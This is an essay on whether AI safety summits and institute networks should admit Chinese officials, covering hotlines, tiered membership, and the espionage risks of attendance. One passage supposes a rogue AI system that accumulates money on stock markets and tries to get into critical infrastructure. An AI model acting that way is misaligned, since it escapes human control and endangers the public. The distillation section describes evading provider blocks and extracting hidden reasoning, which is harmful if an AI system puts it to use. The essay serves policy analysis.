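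How much a host learns depends on whom the rival sends. Before Bletchley, Sunak's spokesman said that each country would choose its own representative, according to Guernsey Press' *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, but China sent foreign-policy officials who, Singer wrote, wanted export controls lifted. The Americans presumably learned how much Beijing wanted chips but little about Chinese models.

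Almost all of China's AI models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so American testers can download and examine them without a meeting. But Chinese officials can explain which risks their government takes seriously, who is responsible for them, and what it would do after an accident.

Sheehan's version of the argument suits this better. He accepts that an official proves nothing by saying that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but he thinks a conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. He expects that without such information, leaders in each country will assume the other has abandoned safety in order to win, which gives them a reason to do the same. In his version, unlike Chu's, both sides can gain from the same disclosure. But this kind of disclosure takes specialists and repeated meetings, and an annual summit with prepared speeches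 would reveal little.

### Contact in a crisis

In 2024 an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described a scenario in which an autonomous American military system malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US government would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the system's actions were unintended. In another scenario, China learns that an AI system from a leading laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to respond together.

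Karson and Koh explain why existing hotlines would work poorly in an AI incident. The telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The people who answer may not know enough about AI to judge what they hear, and the governments have no agreed definition of an AI incident. China has also failed to answer in past crises. It did not take calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. It left the defence link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.

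A government can show anger by refusing to answer, and no AI channel can entirely prevent that. To make this less likely, Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, keep it voluntary, and have officials use it for routine exchanges so that it is working when an emergency comes. They would also limit it to risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions and theft by criminals, and leave accusations against either government to other channels.

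They also want it to be bilateral, because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing agendas. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing planned in September 2026 is bilateral too. Bessent said the dialogue around it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

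The danger of misreading is a good argument for a phone line but a rather poor one for a seat at a summit or in a network of testers. Wider forums can still help governments agree on definitions and introduce the people who would make the calls. They matter most in cases like that of the rogue system from a third country, because that country's government would not be on a line between Washington and Beijing.

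### The Chinese case

Chinese objections to exclusion are partly about status. Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, called the reported plan for a one-day invitation to Bletchley discriminatory and said that China might refuse to come. In the state-run Global Times' *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness* (2023), he said the summit would lose its appeal without China. China came anyway, without a place in Sunak's group. Hosts should probably discount such threats, although China might have reacted worse to a formal public ban than to a quiet division of the programme.

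In *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, Li and Li (2024) objected to China's absence from the network of safety institutes. They said China had chosen to keep its distance from Western efforts to set global norms, yet concluded that others must not exclude it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a country that stays away by choice has not been excluded. Critics who fear that China wants a seat in order to steer a forum would agree with their further claim that China was joining the world's rule-makers and was no longer just a follower.

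Official statements are warmer and vaguer. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Chinese scholars give more detail in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a Concordia AI digest which stresses that their views are not government policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and wants narrow cooperation, including exchanges on safety tests and a way to report incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants those exchanges to be reciprocal, and says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone. Cai's position supports the co-creator argument, though a negotiator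 seeking better terms would say the same.

The scholars disagree on who else should attend. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States can drive the world towards effective governance. Cai rejects a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included.

She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. American supporters of dialogue want to keep several of these disputes off the agenda. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for chips, and MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude both chip controls and pressure over open-source models. Admitting Chinese officials therefore means arguing with them about what counts as safety before discussing how to achieve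 it.

### Officials or scientists

Much of this contact could happen without officials. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust with keeping it going through periods of high tension, and says participants can explore new problems before governments have settled their positions. MacCarthy and Schonander believe such talks helped prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting. The unofficial talks continued after the official ones lapsed, which makes them a useful fallback when governments stop speaking. Sheehan would use them for less sensitive subjects.

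Scientists can agree on which risks are real and how to test for them, and can take those conclusions back to their own laboratories. A host worried about spies can therefore get much of the benefit of technical exchange by inviting scientists without admitting a foreign government, provided the scientists are as independent as they appear.

Participants in unofficial talks cannot speak for a ministry, promise that someone will answer an emergency call, or change a national regulation. Two years of unofficial talks after Geneva did not by themselves restart the official ones. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, similarly warned that important groups might not engage with proposals to slow frontier AI development until the American or Chinese government treated the idea as a priority, or at least as a possibility.

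Officials therefore matter most where governments have to make commitments, though governments can make many of these in bilateral talks. A wider forum needs the rival's officials when it is writing rules it expects the rival to follow.

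## The case for partial admission

Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister, took the middle position in September 2023, the week Cleverly confirmed China's invitation to Bletchley. "We're not going to invite China to every single part of the summit," he said in Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*. He argued that nobody setting up rules for AI could ignore the world's second-biggest economy. He also wanted to avoid the kind of separate regulatory systems that already divide the internet, though he expected democracies to regulate AI differently because their privacy concerns differed.

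These reasons are diplomatic, and the compromise suited Britain because it gave something to both Beijing and Britain's allies. Politico had earlier reported that American and EU officials would prefer China to stay away, although a White House spokeswoman later said that Washington was fine with China attending. Partial admission also works as a security measure only if it keeps the rival's officials away from sensitive material without excluding them from the work that justified inviting them.

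### Ways to limit access

A host that splits its agenda first works out what people would disclose in each session. It then moves the sensitive items into separate sessions, with their own papers and room, and invites the rival to the rest. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, sorted the institutes' work in roughly this way. They thought members could safely share definitions of an AI incident, for example, but might want to withhold details of how a company had built its model. Test results were harder to classify, because some affect national security and companies may give testers less access if they expect the results to be shared.

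*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) does a similar exercise for unofficial US-China talks. It considers only what might leak through discussion of the agenda topics, and expressly sets aside the risk that attending makes people easier to spy on. Splitting an agenda has the same limit, because it does not stop a delegate who has come to cultivate a contact.

Vetting is meant to catch delegates sent to spy. The host asks for names and job titles some weeks ahead, has its security service check them, and refuses a visa or requests a replacement if the service finds a problem. A cap on delegation size makes the remaining delegates easier to track. But the checks catch only people the service already has reason to suspect, and an intelligence agency can question an ordinary diplomat when he gets home.

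A host that asks for diplomats instead of engineers, because engineers would understand more of what they heard, loses much of what it hoped to learn, as the Americans found in Geneva. For a meeting about testing, inviting two or three named specialists is probably better than inviting a large delegation of generalists.

The venue matters too. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland, mainly so that both sides feel comfortable. A hired conference hall also has no test systems nearby and no office network that visitors could connect to. Staff from OpenAI and other American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI, citing the Financial Times, named Anthropic and Cohere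 among the companies, and Tsinghua University and state-backed bodies on the Chinese side.

Moving a meeting abroad protects buildings and computers, but not what attendees know or carry on their phones. The host also loses control of security, since a government can watch a foreign delegation more easily in its own capital than in Geneva. A hotel in the host country, some distance from the laboratories, may be safer, even if the rival likes it less.

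Finally, the host can set an end date for cooperation. Adan and colleagues suggest working groups that exist only to finish one project, such as building a particular safety test. If working with a Chinese institution goes badly, the trouble lasts only as long as the project, and the members can draw on that experience when deciding whether to invite it again. Letting a project lapse is much less insulting than expelling a member. But participants keep whatever they learned, so an end date is better at limiting political commitments than at preventing leaks.

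### Tiers for the International Network

Adan and colleagues proposed three classes of membership for the safety institutes' Network shortly before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network had ten initial members and hardly any formal structure.

| | Who would qualify | Say in decisions | Shared resources | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body | Full vote | All | Leads working groups |
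| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Observes, without a vote | Some | Joins working groups |
| Observer member | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | None | Some | Joins particular groups or projects as an expert |

China did not fit neatly into any class of membership. Several Chinese institutions did work like that of the foreign institutes, but China had no official institute. Adan and colleagues therefore also intended associate membership for countries that did substantial safety work but that core members were reluctant to work with closely, because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. As an associate, the Chinese government could discuss shared risks without core members having to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. Adan and colleagues compared this to the split programme at Bletchley.

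If members did not want the Chinese government at all, they could admit Chinese institutions or individuals as observers. Raimondo had hinted at a similar approach for San Francisco when she talked of inviting Chinese scientists. Adan and colleagues named three institutions and four people as possible observers. Of the four, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have technical backgrounds, and Xue Lan and Qiqi Gao work on policy.

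- The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University studies policy. Its leaders have often expressed concern about extreme risks from AI.

- Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution. It built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing AI models, and a safety test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

- The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, or CAICT, runs its own tests of AI models. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so its government links are the closest of the three.

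It would be rather odd to bar officials but admit CAICT, which is part of a ministry. In its companion paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS deliberately looked for government-linked bodies because they were the closest match to foreign institutes. It also recommended the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is government-backed, and a committee of China's national standards body.

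China has since made the proposal harder to apply. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its official counterpart to the institutes. Most of the organisations in it had already appeared in IAPS's paper. China can now argue that it meets the main condition for core membership, and members who offered it only an associate's seat would have to say openly that they did so out of distrust.

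An associate's seat would probably give away less than it seems to, because the plan keeps the most sensitive material from the Network as a whole. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models through it, even among core members. They thought methods for national-security tests might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. A Chinese associate would still have regular contact with the people who run the tests, and this contact is what worries security officials.

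### Scientists instead of officials

A host can also exclude a rival state's officials but invite its scientists. The October 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang started with fellow computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

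The scientists' statements have become more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for red lines that AI developers should not cross (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice later that year, they wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would stay within those lines (*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Noema).

The London meeting in April 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The participants expected people with few resources to gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model would need testing before release, and to put them into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The full statement is in Tsinghua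 AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

That is more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration, and the scientists spent three days on it. But governments would have to adopt the thresholds and the compact, which the scientists can only recommend.

Other forums mix the two groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) came out of a scientific exchange that Singapore organised in May 2026. It lists researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University alongside one from Japan's safety institute. Chinese and Japanese experts could work on the same document even though only Japan belongs to the International Network.

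The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, gives states a limited role. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments on the panel can comment but can't block a finding.

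To limit leaks from unofficial meetings, Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers make rules against sharing technical specifics and choose participants who are likely to follow them. They also recommend keeping who said what confidential, and inviting people from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two rivals.

Participants in unofficial talks often want official ones too. In October 2025, former officials and experts from the United States and China met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. Their agenda included proposals for more communication between the two governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official AI talks to be revived, Concordia AI reported.

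### Concordia AI at OpenAI

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, a summary of a Politico report for the local news site SFist, that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down advanced AI if the United States did the same.

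Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise, and its people do not speak for the Chinese government. It has done this kind of work for years. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out its report on AI safety in China at the Bletchley summit, and Concordia says it later briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind.

The visit seems to have caused no row, even though Concordia's staff were inside the offices of a leading AI company, talking to its engineers. Maxwell reported no criticism of it, although two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. By contrast, MPs protested for weeks about a vice minister's attendance at Bletchley, where he would spend his time in a country house full of other delegates.

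Visitors who give a briefing mostly provide information to the audience, and if they are escorted to a meeting room, they need not see anything secret. But the audience's questions show what it is working on or worried about. If the concern is access to people who know how to build advanced AI, the visit deserved at least as much care as the Bletchley guest list, but a government rule about officials would not have covered it.

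### Objections

Partial admission can offend the invited state. A China Daily editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation might wait on the sidelines while "like-minded" countries made the decisions. The editorial demanded full participation, but China attended the summit anyway.

Beijing might not always be so accommodating, and inviting company staff instead of officials doesn't guarantee attendance either. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip in July 2026. The advisers had arrived as Washington was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

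Sensitive conversations can also continue in the corridors. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to encourage socialising because it builds trust, and Guest and Williams point out that a participant might deliberately reveal something to build trust. The informal parts of a meeting may help cooperation most and be the hardest to supervise. A host can brief its own side beforehand and hold closed sessions in another building, so that nobody goes straight from discussing secret results to a coffee break with rival officials.

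Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones, but did not think this a reason to exclude them. They noted that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, the best-known unofficial meetings of the Cold War, were in a similar position. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 dialogue in Beijing, gets money from both the central and the city government.

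A host should assume that whatever a Chinese scientist hears may reach Beijing. When the discussion covers published research and opinions about risk, that is usually the reason to invite one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, on a 2025 conference in Shanghai, reported that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo a few months earlier, had warned about loss of control over AI. Someone with that access can pass warnings to China's leaders, but could also pass on secrets. Inviting scientists instead of officials limits what a government can negotiate at a meeting much more than what it can find out.

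The most serious objection is that second-class membership may produce little cooperation. An associate with no vote hardly counts as a co-creator of the rules, and Adan and colleagues accept that some countries may feel their formal status falls short of their expectations. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the inclusion of leading Chinese AI figures in international forums such as Bletchley with making AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. So limited access may be enough to spread concern about a risk, but probably not to get a government to accept a burdensome rule.

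### A two-day meeting, session by session

Suppose twelve friendly governments, each with a safety institute, plan a two-day meeting and want to involve a rival that has advanced AI companies. The host hires a conference centre across town from its own institute. It asks the rival to send two diplomats and two testing specialists, and to provide their names a month ahead.

- Opening statements, first morning. All four delegates attend. Ministers read prepared speeches, so there is nothing to protect.

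- Incidents and emergency contacts, late morning. The rival's diplomats take a full part, including in the drafting, because only a government can promise that someone will answer the phone.

- What to test models for, first afternoon. The rival's two specialists join in. Everyone works from papers circulated a week earlier, which makes it less likely that somebody will improvise from unpublished work.

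- Dinner. The whole delegation comes. The host has told the other guests which subjects to avoid and asked them to report any unusual approach.

- Unpublished results on biological and cyber risks, second morning. The host holds this at its own institute, without the rival. Some of the twelve may have to stay away too, if they have no agreement to share intelligence.

- Scientific workshop, at the same time in the conference centre. The host invites several of the rival's university researchers by name to discuss published work. The drawback is that the members' best testers will be at the other meeting.

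- Closing session, second afternoon. The governments adopt a short text on incidents, which the rival helped to write. They also start a nine-month project on a common form for reporting incidents, with the rival's specialists in the group, and the project ends unless everyone agrees to renew it.

The rival state misses only one session, which the members would never have held in front of it anyway. If it takes offence and stays away, the members can still compare their results, but they lose the emergency contacts and the joint project. Partial admission is weakest at the dinner, where a delegate who wants to befriend a tester can get a private phone number. Holding the next morning's session in another building would not prevent that.

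## How much espionage risk attendance adds

A rival's intelligence service can target the secrets of an AI safety forum whether or not its government attends. The added risk is how much attendance raises the chance of a loss. At a conference dinner, for example, it is the chance that a rival's delegate learns or arranges something that a hacker, a bribed employee or a stranger in the hotel bar would not have managed.

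The best-documented cases of spying around international meetings and invitations come from finance, sport, chemical weapons and aviation, so they are an imperfect guide to AI. The record is probably also incomplete, because intelligence services hide their successes and victims often don't notice they were spied on.

Attending a forum could let a rival state's delegate overhear a secret, recruit another participant, get into someone's phone or laptop, gain access to a building, or find out what other governments would accept in a negotiation. Some of these risks depend on attendance much more than others.

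### Overheard secrets

Officials need a seat, or at least a pass to the building, to eavesdrop in person, but a rival state can often get the same information second-hand. A state absent from a summit as big as Bletchley could ask a friendly delegation what happened. It may have no such source in a working group of ten institutes, where attendance adds much more espionage risk.

The host decides which papers to hand out, so accidental remarks are the larger worry. A tester might complain over coffee that her team cannot get a new model to refuse a certain kind of request. The remark is useful only to a listener who understands it and did not already know about the problem.

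### Recruitment

Recruiting a source usually takes longer than a conference lasts. An intelligence officer picks someone with access, finds a reason to meet, does the person favours and only later asks for anything confidential. A forum would help an officer find and meet people, but Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, did both without one.

Xu, a deputy division director at China's Ministry of State Security, targeted aviation companies in the United States and elsewhere from at least December 2013, using aliases, front companies and universities, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Employees often received invitations to give talks at Chinese universities, with travel paid and a stipend. While intelligence officers took the guests to dinner, Xu's team hacked or copied the computers left in their hotel rooms.

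In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation in Cincinnati received one of these invitations. The employee gave the talk two months later and met Xu. The FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as the employee. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information and received a two-page document that GE had agreed to release. He then asked for a copy of the file directory on the employee's work computer. On 1 April he travelled to Belgium for a meeting, carrying cash and photographs of the employee, and Belgian authorities arrested him.

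An American jury convicted Xu in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and sentence, according to the Justice Department. China called the charges a "pure fabrication", according to Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation*.

Xu could invite Americans to a meeting in China, where his service could get into their hotel rooms. He did not need a place at an American meeting, which is the kind of access that worries summit hosts. A tester who flies to a rival's capital is therefore more exposed than one who receives a delegation at home. If excluding Chinese officials from a forum in London meant that its members met them in Shanghai instead, exclusion could increase the risk of espionage.

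Attending a forum could still help a recruiter. The people who test the most advanced models are there, and a delegate can see who is talkative, unhappy at work or short of money. Xu had to collect such information from a distance. He told Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, to gather biographical details on possible recruits, and gave him at least nine names. A jury convicted Ji in 2022. Some of this work is easier in AI because researchers put their names, employers and specialities on their papers.

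Rival states can gather intelligence through academic ties as well as through delegations. In October 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that more than 100 academics linked to British institutions had "unwittingly assisted" Chinese espionage. It also warned that continuing to work with one Chinese research institute could lead to criminal charges.

### Phones and laptops

In September 2016, the World Anti-Doping Agency held a conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. Two officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, arrived on 18 September with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. Within about a day, they had broken into the network of a hotel hosting the conference and, through it, the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official staying there. The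 officers' colleagues then used the official's stolen credentials to enter his or her agency's network in Canada.

No court has tested the accusations in this indictment. According to prosecutors, the GRU tried remote hacking first and sent teams abroad when that failed to capture passwords, or when the accounts it had broken into did not have access to the right files. In Rio de Janeiro the same year, its officers allegedly obtained the email credentials of an American anti-doping official who was using hotel Wi-Fi during the Olympic and Paralympic Games.

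Prosecutors did not describe either man in Lausanne as a delegate. The conference helped the men because it put a useful target in a particular hotel on a known date. Excluding Russian officials would not have changed that, but the risk might have been lower if the Canadian official had stayed off the hotel's network.

A delegate has some advantages over a man with an antenna. He can read an open laptop over someone's shoulder, hand out memory sticks, or collect details that make a later fraudulent email convincing. Hosts can tell their own people to bring a spare phone with nothing on it, avoid the local Wi-Fi and refuse memory sticks. They need these rules even if they exclude the rival, because of outsiders like the two in Lausanne. Once everyone follows the rules, a delegate can do little more to a laptop than an outsider can.

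### Access to buildings

Attendance adds the most espionage risk when the host takes visitors inside a place where sensitive work happens. On a laboratory tour, a guest can read screens and whiteboards, learn how the doors and badges work, and possibly leave a device behind. An outsider would have to break in or recruit somebody to do the same.

US counter-intelligence data give a rough idea of how spies use visits and conferences. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at companies that do classified work for the US government. Its *2020 Targeting US Technologies Briefing* lists the five most common ways of making contact as follows.

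| Method of contact | Share |
|---|---|
| Academic résumé | 23% |
| Email | 20% |
| Foreign visit | 18% |
| Professional résumé | 10% |
| Conferences, conventions and trade shows | 9% |

The shares appear alongside the agency's findings on the Near East and may describe only collectors from that region, so they may not reflect how Chinese collectors work. They also cover only the suspicious contacts that somebody noticed. Nor do they measure the chance that a given conference leads to a loss, which would depend on how many conferences took place and how many approaches worked. Still, visits accounted for twice as many of the contacts as conferences did, and résumés and email, which need no meeting, accounted for more than half.

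The GRU also showed that a team can try to break into an organisation's network from just outside its building. On 10 April 2018, four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy employee met them at the airport. On 13 April they parked a rental car at a hotel in The Hague, with its boot facing the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) next door. The boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi and intercepting login details. Dutch military intelligence interrupted them that afternoon and expelled them the same day, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

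The Dutch evidence included a receipt one officer had kept for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. The four had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and the Dutch found that one laptop had been used to research a laboratory at Spiez that works for the OPCW. The laboratory was analysing the chemical agent that Britain had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. American prosecutors said data on the seized equipment also tied it to the hotel in Lausanne. DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018) reported Russia's response that its accusers were living in a fantasy.

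Russia was a member of the OPCW at the time, but membership evidently did not give the GRU what it wanted. Expelling Russia would not have stopped the four men from parking their car at the hotel. They relied on diplomatic passports and an embassy, which a state keeps when another government excludes it from a forum. China has embassies in London and Washington, and a two-day delegation adds little to the cover and local help they can already give an intelligence service.

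### Negotiating positions

At many summits, the most useful secret is what the other governments will settle for. A delegation learns part of this legitimately when the others state their positions. Learning what they withhold usually requires intercepting their communications, which the host is best placed to do.

When Britain hosted two G20 meetings in London in 2009, its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, reportedly monitored delegates' computers and tapped their phones. The Guardian based this report on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The targets included South Africa and Turkey, both traditionally friendly to Britain, according to The Independent's *British spies at GCHQ 'spied on foreign politicians at G20 summit meetings'*. GCHQ also set up internet cafés for the delegates, with software that recorded what they typed (TheJournal.ie's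 *UK 'tapped phones and emails' of other countries at G20 summits*).

GCHQ's main aim appears to have been finding out what foreign delegates planned to do at the conference. Analysts tracked who was phoning whom in real time, and Turkey's finance minister was a target. But the cafés were also meant to give GCHQ "sustained intelligence options" against delegates after they had gone home, according to a leaked document quoted in Silicon UK's *GCHQ Hacked G20 Politicians’ Machines In 2009*. According to the same leaks, the NSA was interested in the communications of Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president.

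At an AI forum, a rival that knew half the members would accept a weaker text could hold out for one. But it can learn this without attending, by hacking a foreign ministry or asking a government friendly to both sides. The loss is also fairly short-lived, because a negotiating position is worth little once the negotiation ends, whereas a way around a model's safeguards stays useful until someone blocks it.

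### What the guests have to fear

A host should expect visiting delegations to worry about espionage too. There is no public evidence that Britain spied on delegates at Bletchley, but after reports of British spying on G20 delegates, a Chinese security official would have had good reason not to rule it out. The host chooses the venue, runs the network and often recommends the hotel. A rival's delegates can protect themselves by bringing phones with no data on them and saying only what is in their instructions, but then the host learns less from inviting them.

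Beijing has been cautious about visitors too. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting American advisers from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year on China's military, economic and technological development. Razdan reported that the trip, to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, was the first of its kind in seven years. The group met government officials and think-tank experts but could not get many of the company meetings it wanted. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called that "itself a data point".

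Analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, which is broader than a fear of spying. But the commission was openly there to collect information about Chinese AI for a foreign legislature, so a Chinese company could have seen a reason to stay away without suspecting any secret activity.

### Routes that need no invitation

Hackers do not need to attend a forum to steal information. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) warned US hospitals in August 2026 about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China that was going after military targets and critical infrastructure. The warning was not specifically about AI companies, but AI companies and safety institutes also depend on networks that a skilled group can attack at any time.

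An insider has better access than almost any guest. At Xu's trial, prosecutors showed that he had recruited employees at a French aircraft-engine maker's plant in China. In 2013 he had one of them put malware on the computer of a French colleague who often visited the plant, to reach the company's network in France. The Westminster case, which prosecutors later dropped, also concerned an alleged insider, and neither case involved a delegation.

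The route most specific to AI is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of having distilled American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

According to the agencies, a company gets access by opening accounts under false pretences, or by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among its developers. It sends its questions through cloud providers, resellers that remove identifying details, and proxies that hide the country of origin. Some prompts ask the model to explain how it reached an answer it has already given, reasoning that developers normally hide. If the American provider blocks one route, the traffic automatically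 switches to another. The company then trains its own model on the answers. These details are in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The alleged distillation is on a scale far beyond anything a delegate could carry home. Moonshot sent millions of queries to 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fox News reported. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar complaint in an April 2026 warning (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

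The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's part, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop summarised their view as tacit encouragement without direction. The agencies accepted that distillation is a valid and common technique, but objected to the deception and scale of the campaigns. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that their proposed defences included having providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

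China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of "double standards" and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. It also said American security agencies were interfering in ordinary commerce to help private companies, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, and offered talks on AI in the same statement.

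Xinhua's report does not address the specific claims about false accounts and proxies. But much of the public case against the accused comes from American companies that compete with them and from the US government, which wants to protect those companies. The general charge is plausible, but outsiders cannot check most of the numbers.

Supporters of exclusion can fairly cite distillation as evidence that Chinese companies badly want what American laboratories have. But that risk exists whether or not Chinese officials attend a summit, because someone with a credit card and a proxy can query an American model remotely.

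Distillation is a limited substitute for attending a forum, because it copies how a model behaves but does not provide the model itself, the methods behind it or a safety institute's unpublished test results. To get those, a rival state would need a hacker, an insider or possibly an indiscreet delegate. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood treated older kinds of theft and espionage as a continuing threat alongside the methods unique to AI.

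### How the other routes change the sum

Attendance adds less risk when a secret is already easy to steal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 60% chance of getting a test method through hackers and insiders, and that a delegate has an independent 3% chance of learning it at a meeting. The chance that both fail is 0.40 × 0.97, or 38.8%, so the total risk is 61.2%, of which the delegate adds 1.2 percentage points. If the institute had better security and the other routes had only a 10% chance, the total would be 12.7% and the delegate would add 2.7 points.

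Who attends a forum matters more for espionage risk as laboratories and institutes become harder to break into. A badly protected institute would reduce its risk more by spending money on network security than by debating who attends.

This sum is correct only if the routes are independent, and they may not be. A delegate who brings home a tester's private phone number and the names of her colleagues could help the hackers succeed. If that raised their chance of success from 60% to 65%, the total risk would be about 66%, and attendance would have added six points instead of 1.2. This kind of help is the best reason to worry about informal contact at a meeting where nobody discusses secrets.

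### When the risk outweighs the benefit

A host that cares only about espionage and results should exclude the rival if the added risk of espionage multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds the added chance of a useful result multiplied by the value of that result.

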